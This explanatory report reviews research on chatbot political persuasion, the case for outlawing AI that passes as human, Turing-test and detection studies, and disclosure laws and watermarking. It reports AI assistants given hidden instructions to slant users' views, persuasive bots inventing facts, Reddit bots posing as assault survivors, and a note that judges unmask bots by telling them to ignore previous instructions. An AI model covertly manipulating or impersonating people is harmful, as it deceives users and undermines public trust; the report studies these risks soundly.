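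That result compares a personalised AI with a human who had no personal details. Isolating the value of the details requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The paper originally reported a significant difference in that comparison too, but in *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report a calculation error. The corrected difference is not statistically significant, and they now say this comparison cannot establish a benefit from personalisation.

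Larger studies have found little benefit from personalising arguments. In the UK study, three ways of personalising them added 0.4 points on average, and none added more than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the UK study, however, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written.

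### Persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the chatbots' claims in the UK study as accurate, using AI checkers that they validated against professional fact-checkers. But the chatbots tended to be less accurate in the settings where they were more persuasive. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information in its arguments, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one of the studies.

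The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling a model to invent information made it less accurate without making it more persuasive. A model generating 25 factual claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones. In the American, Canadian and Polish experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts.

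In the contest with debaters, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought the partner had lied. A law requiring campaign bots to be accurate would therefore protect voters from some false beliefs, but the bots would probably keep most of their persuasive power.

### From opinions to actions

Besides changing minds, a campaign needs to get its supporters to vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

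The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not gain the most petition signatures. Providing information changed minds best but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so opinion studies may miss how well a bot can turn out supporters. Lin and colleagues found small signs of this before the 2024 election, when Trump and Harris supporters rated themselves about 2.5 points more likely to vote after talking with a chatbot that backed their candidate. But signing a petition takes much less work than going to a polling place, and people's ratings of how likely they are to vote don't show whether they voted.

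### When people use a chatbot for other things

Participants in almost all these studies had agreed to discuss politics for money. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They built an assistant with common features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. One group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups kept the ordinary assistant. After eight weeks, some people in the other groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

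The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure that compares a change with how much people's answers normally vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If a payment of $1,500 a month had been on the ballot, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size. The open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

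One reason is that the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mention the subject. The mentions were also brief. Even after adjusting for the people the arguments never reached, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. Users also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

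The participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, and the hidden instructions were deliberately mild. A company could give stronger instructions or train a model to persuade. But the researchers chose an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, and they expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

### Evidence from real campaigns

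Voters consulted chatbots before the US midterms of November 2026. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described people using them to research their ballots and choose candidates. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates.

However, such questions made up a tiny part of what people asked. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These figures are compatible with the survey in which nearly 5% of UK voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote, because someone can have hundreds of conversations in a year and ask about voting in only one of them.

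Campaigns can use AI to start conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that midterm campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. But voters can ignore a text, and reaching them costs money even if the conversation is almost free. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of getting the voter's attention, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those prices, AI would make persuasion cheaper but would hardly give campaigns a new kind of power.

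A participant in an experiment usually answers the final question minutes after hearing one side. Voters in a campaign also hear from the other side, and from friends, newspapers and television, before they vote. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on votes at less than one percentage point.

None of these figures shows whether AI changed an election result. The American experiment, run two months before the 2024 vote, measured only its own participants' intentions. The tests of chatbots before Brazil's 2026 election showed whether the chatbots would name a candidate, not whether anyone followed the advice. A campaign could learn more by randomly choosing which voters its bot contacts, then using public records to compare the two groups' turnout and a survey to compare their choices.

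### How many votes?

A rough calculation shows how much depends on reach. Suppose that a million people will vote in a state, and that a campaign's chatbot has a full conversation with 50,000 of them. Then:

votes gained = voters reached × change in vote × share of the change that lasts

In a presidential race, if a third of the 2.1-point gain for Harris lasts until election day, the campaign gains 50,000 × 0.021 × 1/3, or 350 votes. If all of those voters would otherwise have chosen the opponent, the margin changes by 700 votes, or 0.07% of the total. The table gives results under other assumptions.

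| Case | Voters reached | Change in vote | Share that lasts | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential race, a month before the vote | 50,000 | 2.1 points | One third | 350 |
| Same race, on the eve of the vote | 50,000 | 2.1 points | All | 1,050 |
| Canadian election, a month before the vote | 50,000 | 5.0 points | One third | About 830 |
| Unfamiliar ballot measure, a month before the vote | 50,000 | 21 points | One third | 3,500 |
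| General assistant with a hidden slant | 300,000 | 1 point | All | 3,000 |

The first three rows use the vote intentions that Lin and colleagues measured, and the last two use the hypothetical vote on basic income. The ballot measure row assumes that the bot can find 50,000 people who disagree with it and that a third of the effect persists, as in the candidate experiment. The last row assumes that three in ten voters use the same assistant up to election day, and its 1-point effect might be zero.

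Most of these numbers are probably too high for a real campaign. If the bot contacts 50,000 people but only one in ten replies at any length, the first row falls to 35 votes. An opponent's bot would also cancel much of the gain. If both bots reached 50,000 people, the American figures would leave Harris about 120 votes ahead of where she started. A presidential campaign would gain more by spending heavily on reach than by making its bot a little more eloquent. A local referendum with little press coverage looks much more vulnerable.

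### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

AI's persuasiveness can also help voters. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than the open argument about basic income had on opinions. Other research has found that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so the benefit depends on who instructs it.

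*A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* proposes chatbots that help voters research the candidates. They could adapt explanations to what a voter already knows and work in dozens of languages. The paper also lists invented facts and political bias as risks. Whether voters end up better informed depends partly on what the chatbot replaces, which may be an attack advertisement. In the contest with debaters, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

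### Which scope the evidence supports

Of the five possible scopes for a ban on AI electioneering, the evidence best supports the one covering chatbots that canvass voters for a campaign. The large effects came from open, sustained argument, which such chatbots would supply. Labelling them might not be enough, since labels have not so far made AI messages less persuasive. The likely gain in votes is modest, though, so the case for a ban depends on how many voters these chatbots come to reach.

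A ban on any campaign use would go too far, because it would also cover drafting an email, which a person can do nearly as well, and sorting a list of donors, which persuades nobody. These experiments did not test deepfakes or unlabelled advertisements, the two narrowest scopes for a ban, so the argument for banning them rests on deception instead.

The broadest version of Suleyman's ban, under which an assistant would refuse even to compare two candidates, has the weakest support. People rarely ask for voting advice, and a refusal would not prevent the kind of hidden slant that Velez and colleagues tested, in which an assistant inserted its arguments into conversations about jobs and money. They suggest that independent auditors could detect this by repeatedly asking a company's chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political.

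## Why forbid AI systems that pass as people?

Someone who gets a message from a stranger normally assumes that a person wrote it, and much of public life depends on that assumption being right. People who want to outlaw counterfeit people are mostly worried that AI systems will make it unreliable. Persuasion alone would be a weak reason to require chatbots to be labelled as machines, since labels have not so far made their arguments less persuasive.

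### Dennett's argument

Daniel Dennett made the case in The Atlantic in May 2023, eleven months before he died. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes the main passages. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Money works because people can accept a banknote without investigating it.
2. Counterfeiting weakens that trust, even among people who never receive a fake note, so societies have punished it severely.
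3. Civic life depends in a similar way on people trusting that they are dealing with other people.
4. AI now lets anybody make counterfeit people, and humans can hardly help treating something that talks sensibly as a person.
5. Whoever controls the counterfeits can manipulate those who trust them, and people who notice this may stop trusting or listening to anyone.
6. Democracy needs citizens who are informed and paying attention, and it loses them in either case.
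7. The law should therefore forbid both making counterfeit people and passing them on.

The claim that people can hardly help treating these AI systems as if they had minds comes from Dennett's philosophy of mind. He used "intentional stance" for the habit of predicting what something will do by assuming it has beliefs and desires. He thought fluent conversation triggers this habit even in experts.

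Dennett called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", partly because software, unlike a nuclear bomb, can reproduce. He wanted a watermark like the one that protects banknotes. He also wanted the companies involved to be strictly liable, so that a prosecutor would not have to prove negligence or bad intent.

### Harari, Marcus and Suleyman

Yuval Noah Harari made the same comparison with money at a United Nations summit in July 2023. He proposed 20 years in prison for anyone who fakes people, or who allows fake people on their platform without effective countermeasures, as Mollman (2023) reports in *Tech execs should face ‘20 years in jail’*. The head of a social network could go to prison over bots that someone else made. Harari would still let companies build humanlike AI, as long as nobody publicly passes it off as a real person. He thought an AI doctor could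 be very helpful if patients know it is an AI. Dennett's wording goes further because it covers making a counterfeit, though his watermark proposal suggests he would have accepted AI that is labelled as AI.

Harari's main concern is democratic conversation. He argues that if millions of bots write posts that are more appealing than human ones, humans lose control of public debate. In *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?* (2024), he adds that people who argue politics with a disguised bot waste time trying to persuade something that can't be persuaded, and that whatever they reveal about themselves helps the bot hone its arguments. Disclosure would prevent the wasted time, because people could decline to argue. What they reveal seems to help the bot less than Harari supposed, since personalising arguments made them little more persuasive in the large persuasion experiments.

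The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus revived Dennett's proposal in 2026 in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*. He wrote it after seeing a new deepfake video and learning that people could have OpenClaw, an AI agent, pose as a human on phone calls. Marcus wants a US law against presenting machine output as human. The law would also stop chatbots from using the first person, and ban deepfakes of living people's voices and images made without their consent, with exceptions such as obvious parody. The first-person rule would affect nearly every chatbot, including those that nobody mistakes for a person.

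Unlike the others, Mustafa Suleyman is worried about people who know they are talking to a machine. In an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he argued that developers could soon build AI that seems conscious, whether or not it is, and that some users would become convinced that it suffers and campaign for its rights. He wants companies to avoid building AI that claims to have feelings or desires.

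### Four kinds of fake

"Fake person" can mean at least four things, and Dennett's argument fits some of them much better than others.

| Case | Example | Who is misled? | Does Dennett's argument cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a real person | A cloned politician's voice recommends an investment | Anyone who takes it for the politician | Yes, if it passes for the original |
| Invented person who hides being AI | Software runs a dating profile | Anyone who replies | Yes, this is the central case |
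| Disclosed companion with a human manner | An app says it is AI but has a name, a voice and moods | Nobody, about what it is | Mostly not |
| Fictional or artistic character | An AI innkeeper chats with players in a video game | Nobody | No |

Imitating a real person harms the person copied as well as the audience. Marcus mentions a Canadian who lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to scammers using a deepfaked video of Mark Carney. But it is also possible to copy a person without deceiving anyone. The philosophers Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel trained a GPT-3 chatbot on Dennett's writings and asked experts on his work to tell its answers from his. The experts did better than chance but were sometimes fooled. The experiment wasn't counterfeiting, because they knew that some of the answers came from a machine. Consent and disclosure may not remove every problem, however. The philosophers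 John Danaher and Sven Nyholm think that digital copies of people carry significant risks that are hard to mitigate, according to *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates*, on Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions.

The hardest case for a ban is a companion app that openly says it is an AI. If people can't resist treating a fluent machine as a person, telling them the truth may not protect them. Two of Harari's own examples suggest this. The Google engineer Blake Lemoine lost his job after publicly defending the personhood of LaMDA, a chatbot he was working on. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 to kill the Queen, after encouragement from a chatbot "girlfriend" on Replika, an app that openly sells AI companions. A ban on passing as human would have changed nothing in either case. The danger was emotional attachment, which Suleyman's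 limits on design, or rules about how companions respond to talk of violence, would address more directly.

A fictional character becomes counterfeit only if the audience doesn't know it is fictional, as when fans believe an AI singer is a real woman. Someone who uses AI to correct their English is not a counterfeit person, because a real person is responsible for the words. This distinction will matter to anyone drafting a law, since text from a counterfeit person can look identical to text that a real person corrected with AI.

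### Can people tell?

Dennett assumed that AI can pass as human. In 2023 that was partly a prediction, but there is now good evidence for it, at least in text.

In a Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a human judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran 1,023 five-minute games with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies (*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, 2026). They told some models to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When GPT-4.5 used that persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, won 56% of its games.

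Without the persona, the two models won only 36% and 38% of the time. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23% of the time, which shows that the judges could recognise a weak imitation. Most of the models' ability to pass as human therefore came from a page of instructions, which anyone can write. "It's relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans," Jones said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

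More time did not help the judges. In a follow-up with 205 people and 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama 56%. Judges who knew more about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than the others. Most judges made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. Judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few people would try either on someone they had just met.

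The experiment made a machine easier to detect than in ordinary life in some ways and harder in others. The judges knew that one of the two was a machine and were trying to find it, whereas someone on a dating site may not be looking. But the judges had no money at stake, the messages were short, and nobody could ask to meet. GPT-4.5 was also told to play a character, while the real people were not, which may partly explain why it beat them.

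Speech was harder to fake in one recent test. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified 73% of spoken dialogues, and 84% of those between a person and a machine.

Software can sometimes identify AI systems that people mistake for humans. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reused 557 pairs of conversations from the Turing test. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, picked the human in 89% of pairs, compared with 55% for the original judges. But it could compare a real person's conversation with the machine's. Its accuracy fell to 77% when it classified conversations one at a time, as someone with a single suspicious message would have to do. The conversations were also full of trick questions meant to expose a machine, and the AI models in them were older than most of the detectors.

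### A test on people who did not know

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used dozens of accounts to pass off AI-written comments as human on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The bots wrote more than a thousand comments. Humans checked the comments before posting them, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists some of the people the bots claimed to be, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

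According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often users marked their view as changed. The draft also said that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments", iAfrica reports. Reddit's spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. The persuasion figures are uncertain because the team decided not to publish the study and outsiders have had little chance to examine the comparison.

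The invented identities suggest that disclosure could reduce persuasion after all. An argument about taxes can be just as good if a machine wrote it, but a claim to have survived an assault persuades readers because they believe the writer lived through it, and a label would reveal that nobody did. The draft's headline figures don't show how much of the effect came from such claims.

The forum's moderators, who learned of the experiment only after it had ended, complained to the university. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands against the researchers. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had warned the team that the project would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment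 using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning.

According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, the researchers replied that their work could help communities protect themselves from malicious uses of AI. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias answered that the experiment was plainly unethical and had failed the people it may have manipulated. The fact that so many people felt wronged supports Dennett's view that forum users rely on each other being real, but it doesn't show that they stopped trusting the forum afterwards.

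### False crowds

A disguised bot deceives the people it talks to, and thousands of them could also mislead everyone else about what the public thinks. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in 2026) describes AI personas that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. If one operator controls a thousand of those voices, readers may count them as a thousand independent judgements, and even careful reading of the posts would not reveal the mistake.

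The strongest reason to ban AI systems from posing as people, rather than ban them from persuading anyone, is that labelled bots could still argue but readers would not count them as people.

Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional, and past experience gives some reason to doubt them. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Those accounts needed human staff, and AI would remove much of that cost, but operators would still have to get people to read the posts.

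Online surveys provide better data on how AI could fake a crowd. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answered surveys as an invented person, with a consistent background and a memory of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. A campaign could in principle use such agents to fake public support for a policy.

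Westwood showed that AI could do this but didn't measure how often it happens. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how common suspicious responses were. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to learn which ones humans fail, and kept the five that worked best. These included checks for unnatural typing, instructions hidden in text that only software would read, and a set of questions that AI can answer but most people can't. When they ran the survey on seven platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a panel drawn from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person.

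The suspicious answers changed the results. Respondents on the Mechanical Turk panel rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than people tested in person did. Once the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of the tests. The tests never caught it, but using it to complete a survey that paid $1 cost $6.23. That would discourage someone who wants the payment, but not someone who has a budget and wants to change a poll's results.

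Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accuse Westwood of exaggerating the danger and conflating separate risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but Zhang and colleagues' low figure for Prolific is consistent with their view. Much of what looks like AI may also be human, and a ban on counterfeit people would not apply to it. The researcher Leib Litman found that some apparent bots were people abroad with little English who filled in surveys for money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

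These findings support Dennett's claim about AI's abilities more strongly than his prediction about its effects on society. People can't reliably recognise AI in text, and some institutions already have a problem with fakes. But the difference between 6% and 41% suggests that platforms can keep fakes rare if they check who joins. None of these studies measured a general collapse of trust.

### Whose interests does the alarm serve?

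Danaher admires Dennett but thinks his argument is weak. In *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, on Philosophical Disquisitions, he points out that the argument shifts from the claim that counterfeit money threatens trust to the claim that counterfeit people threaten freedom, democracy and civilisation. He then asks who would lose from counterfeit people.

Danaher borrows an idea from Tim Worstall's comment on another philosopher's post about Dennett. Worstall distinguished false coins made of cheap metal, which cheated whoever accepted them, from those made of the right metal but outside the royal mint, which mainly cheated the king of his revenue. Danaher suspects that the fear of counterfeit people is partly like the king's concern about losing revenue. Several early studies found that generative AI helps less skilled workers most, which erodes the advantage of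 highly educated people. Those people, among whom he counts himself, may be defending their status when they warn of a threat to civilisation.

Danaher calls this speculation and adds that the productivity findings may not last, that the companies that own the AI would gain more than any worker, and that Dennett's fears of manipulation could be justified whatever his motives were. A ban on passing as human also would not affect the equalising tools, since a junior employee can use AI to write a better report without anybody inventing a person. Danaher's suspicion is a stronger objection to a ban on making humanlike AI at all, or to Marcus's rule that chatbots may not say "I".

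Other critics accused Dennett of contradicting himself. He held that a system has beliefs whenever it is useful to treat it as having them, so they asked what makes a convincing AI person counterfeit. Danaher replies that having beliefs is not enough to be a person, which may also require sentience or a lasting sense of self. He adds that even if AI systems were people, one company's control of large numbers of them would still be dangerous.

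### Where the comparison with money fails

The political philosopher Eric Schliesser, who commented on a draft of Dennett's essay, disputes the history. *Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023) argues that rulers made counterfeiting a capital crime mainly because it threatened their power, since they needed to control the currency in which they collected taxes and paid salaries. Where gold and silver were scarce, false coins sometimes helped trade. As parliaments took over from kings in the nineteenth century, the death penalty for counterfeiting disappeared and other penalties became lighter. This argument weakens the case for Harari's 20-year sentences more than the case for a ban, since counterfeiting money is still a crime.

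Schliesser also denies that democracy depends on informed consent, which he considers an impossible ideal in a large society. Parties, the press, interest groups and officials make up for what voters don't know. A more modest version of Dennett's argument can survive that objection, because those institutions also need to know roughly how many people want something. A party that reads its mail, or a newspaper that commissions a poll, makes worse decisions if many of the people it hears from are fake, whether or not the real ones are well informed.

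The comparison with money fits disclosure quite well. Play money is legal because nobody mistakes it for real money, and a chatbot that identifies itself as one is in much the same position. But the comparison fails on the question of who decides what is genuine. A central bank issues every real banknote and can tell the public how to check one, and no authority does this for people. Online accounts also have no equivalent of a banknote's security thread, and many real people have good reasons to write under a false name.

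A government could try to fill that gap by certifying who is human, which is what Schliesser fears most. He worries that societies afraid of being deceived will overreact and build a surveillance state to avoid mistaking machines for people. Others could then treat people who can't or won't prove they are human as bots, and Schroeder and colleagues also warn of such false accusations. Schliesser still wants governments to call in experts and start drafting laws now, while weighing the danger of surveillance alongside the danger from companies that profit by fooling people.

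## How could a ban on fake people be enforced?

To punish someone for running a counterfeit person, a government has to prove both that a machine deceived somebody and who was responsible. Marcus called for a US ban and for developing the means to enforce it. No country seems to have banned counterfeit people as broadly as Dennett wanted, but several have laws requiring AI systems to identify themselves. These laws differ considerably in whom they hold responsible.

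### California's 2018 bot law

California's bot law, which Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* calls the first in the United States, is narrow. Under the State of California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), using a bot to communicate online with someone in California is illegal only if all of these are true:

- All or nearly all of the account's activity is automated.
- The person using the bot intends to mislead someone about its being artificial.
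- They do so to deceive that person knowingly about the content of the message.
- Their aim is to sell something or to influence a vote.

The law applies only if a bot deceives people about the content of its messages, so a bot that poses as a retired nurse but says only true things about a hospital ballot measure is arguably legal, although a court might count the invented career as part of the content. The law probably wouldn't have covered the Zurich researchers' bots on Reddit either, because they were not selling anything or seeking votes.

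The law makes only the person or organisation using the bot liable and places no duties on platforms. Clearly and conspicuously disclosing that the bot is a bot is a complete defence. The law sets no penalty, so prosecutors would probably rely on the state's general law against unfair competition, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Nobody appears to have paid a penalty for breaking the bot law since it took effect in July 2019. This is not very surprising, because a prosecutor has to prove two kinds of deception by an anonymous account.

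LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that a bill to amend the 2018 law passed the State Assembly by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025. A Senate committee shelved the bill that August, and the 2018 wording still stands.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, does not require any intent to deceive. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, in most cases to December 2027, but left Article 50's transparency duties in place, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The only exception was for generative systems already on the market, which got four more months to start marking their output. That period ended on 2 December, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

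The European Commission's *Article 50* divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. A provider must design a chatbot so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Providers of generative AI must also mark its output in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

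The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* interprets the deepfake rule broadly enough to cover people who don't exist but plausibly could. A professional user therefore has to label a realistic video of an invented woman as well as a fake video of a real one.

Under the same guidance, the provider's duty to inform applies only when the AI itself communicates with someone, not when a human passes its words on. If a fraudster pastes a chatbot's replies into a dating app by hand, the chatbot's provider doesn't have to inform the victim. The fraudster doesn't have to label the messages either, because text is not a deepfake and romantic messages are not a matter of public interest. The provider still has to mark the text so that software can detect it, but otherwise the victim has to rely on ordinary fraud law. Private use is also exempt, although someone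 who regularly makes money from it counts as professional.

National authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office takes over if one company makes both the system and the underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large platform. Many governments were late, and by March 2026 only eight member states had given the Commission a contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Regulators seem to have issued no fines in the first four months.

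### China's labels and companion rules

China puts duties on AI services, platforms and users at once. Under the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since September 2025, a service that generates content must add a hidden label to the file's metadata and, in many cases, a label that people can see or hear. Users who post such content must declare it. Platforms then check each file and apply one of three labels:

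1. If the hidden label is there, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
2. If it is missing but the user has declared the content, the platform says that it may be AI-generated.
3. If neither applies but the platform finds other traces of AI, it says that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

The service may provide a version without the visible label if a user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling. It must then keep logs for at least six months, which investigators can use as a starting point. The rules prohibit maliciously removing or forging labels. They leave all penalties to other laws.

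Separate Chinese rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction, such as AI girlfriends, but not customer service bots. Providers must tell users that they are not talking to a real person, and must remind anyone who seems addicted. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the highest fine at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm. That is very small by European standards, but officials can also order a provider to close the service.

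China has by far the largest enforcement record. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports action against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, some of them for using AI to impersonate public figures. An earlier phase of the campaign, which began in April, dealt with another 26,000 accounts, according to 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026). These totals also include false news, vulgar content and material harmful to children, so we can't tell from them how many accounts posed as people. In a set of police cases that August, most of the offenders received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges, but they had spread rumours about companies, for example with fake videos of car crashes (Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026)).

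### Newer American chatbot laws

Several US states have passed disclosure laws that are easier to enforce than California's bot law, because the state does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. All of them put the duty to disclose on the business that runs the chatbot.

| Law | When the business must disclose | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2024, narrowed in 2025 | When a consumer clearly asks; without being asked in some high-risk professional services | Up to $2,500 per violation |
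| Maine, 2025 | When a reasonable consumer might think the chatbot is human | Those of the state's unfair trade law |
| New York, companions, in force since November 2025 | At the start, and every three hours in a long conversation | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, companions, in force since January 2026 | When a reasonable person would think the chatbot is human | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

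These laws have little record of enforcement so far. They are suited to businesses that have an address and a product to sell. They would mostly not cover a crowd of fake voters on a social network, because Utah and Maine regulate dealings with consumers and the other two laws regulate companion apps.

### Dennett's banknotes

All these laws can be enforced only if somebody can tell machine output from human output. Dennett proposed a safeguard modelled on the one used for banknotes. Central banks print a pattern of small rings, called the EURion constellation, on many notes. Software in copiers and scanners detects the pattern and blocks copying of any page that contains it.

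In the passage quoted by Wadler (2023) in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, Dennett proposes a similar system for AI. Developers would build an almost indelible pattern into everything their systems produce, and software in phones, computers and televisions would recognise it and interrupt the fake message with a warning. Dennett admits that this depends on the manufacturers' cooperation. He also calls the banknote system "not foolproof", though too costly for almost anyone to defeat.

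But a central bank marks the real notes, so a forger who copies one faithfully also copies the mark. Dennett would instead mark the fakes, which works only if whoever supplies the AI adds the mark. Messages from an unmarked model would carry no warning, and people used to seeing warnings might trust those messages more.

### Watermarks

A watermark is the nearest existing thing to Dennett's pattern. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a well-known method for text in 2023. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, choosing among many plausible candidates. The method works like this:

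1. Before each choice, a secret key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary at random into favoured and unfavoured words.
2. The model leans slightly towards the favoured ones, which readers don't notice.
3. Someone who has the key later repeats the division and counts how many favoured words the text contains.

If the watermark favours half the vocabulary, a person who doesn't know the key will use about 100 favoured words in a text of 200. A count of 130 or more would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts, so it is strong evidence of the watermark. In a message of 20 words, the same proportion, at least 13 favoured words, happens by chance about 13% of the time. Watermarks are therefore much better at identifying an essay than a short message, although an investigator could add up the counts across a whole conversation.

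A watermark can show that a particular company's system produced some content, but a missing watermark doesn't show that a human produced it, because many models add no watermark and heavy rewriting weakens one. A watermark also can't distinguish a counterfeit person from a real one who asked AI to correct their English. It does little harm to privacy if it identifies only the system. If it also identified the user, anyone with the key to read it could trace an anonymous writer.

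The EU's code of practice on marking AI content calls on companies to combine a watermark with signed metadata and to give the public a free way to check for both. By 18 November 2026 it had 266 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to the European Commission (2026). IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, notes that no current technique meets all four of the AI Act's criteria for marking, which are effectiveness, reliability, robustness and interoperability. For now, fact-checkers have to try each company's detector in turn. Signatories have until February 2027 under the code to fix that.

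The marking of AI-generated text is also behind, even though most counterfeit people introduce themselves in text. According to the Yicai report, OpenAI was marking images and audio by August 2026 but only planned to extend its methods to text.

### Signed provenance records

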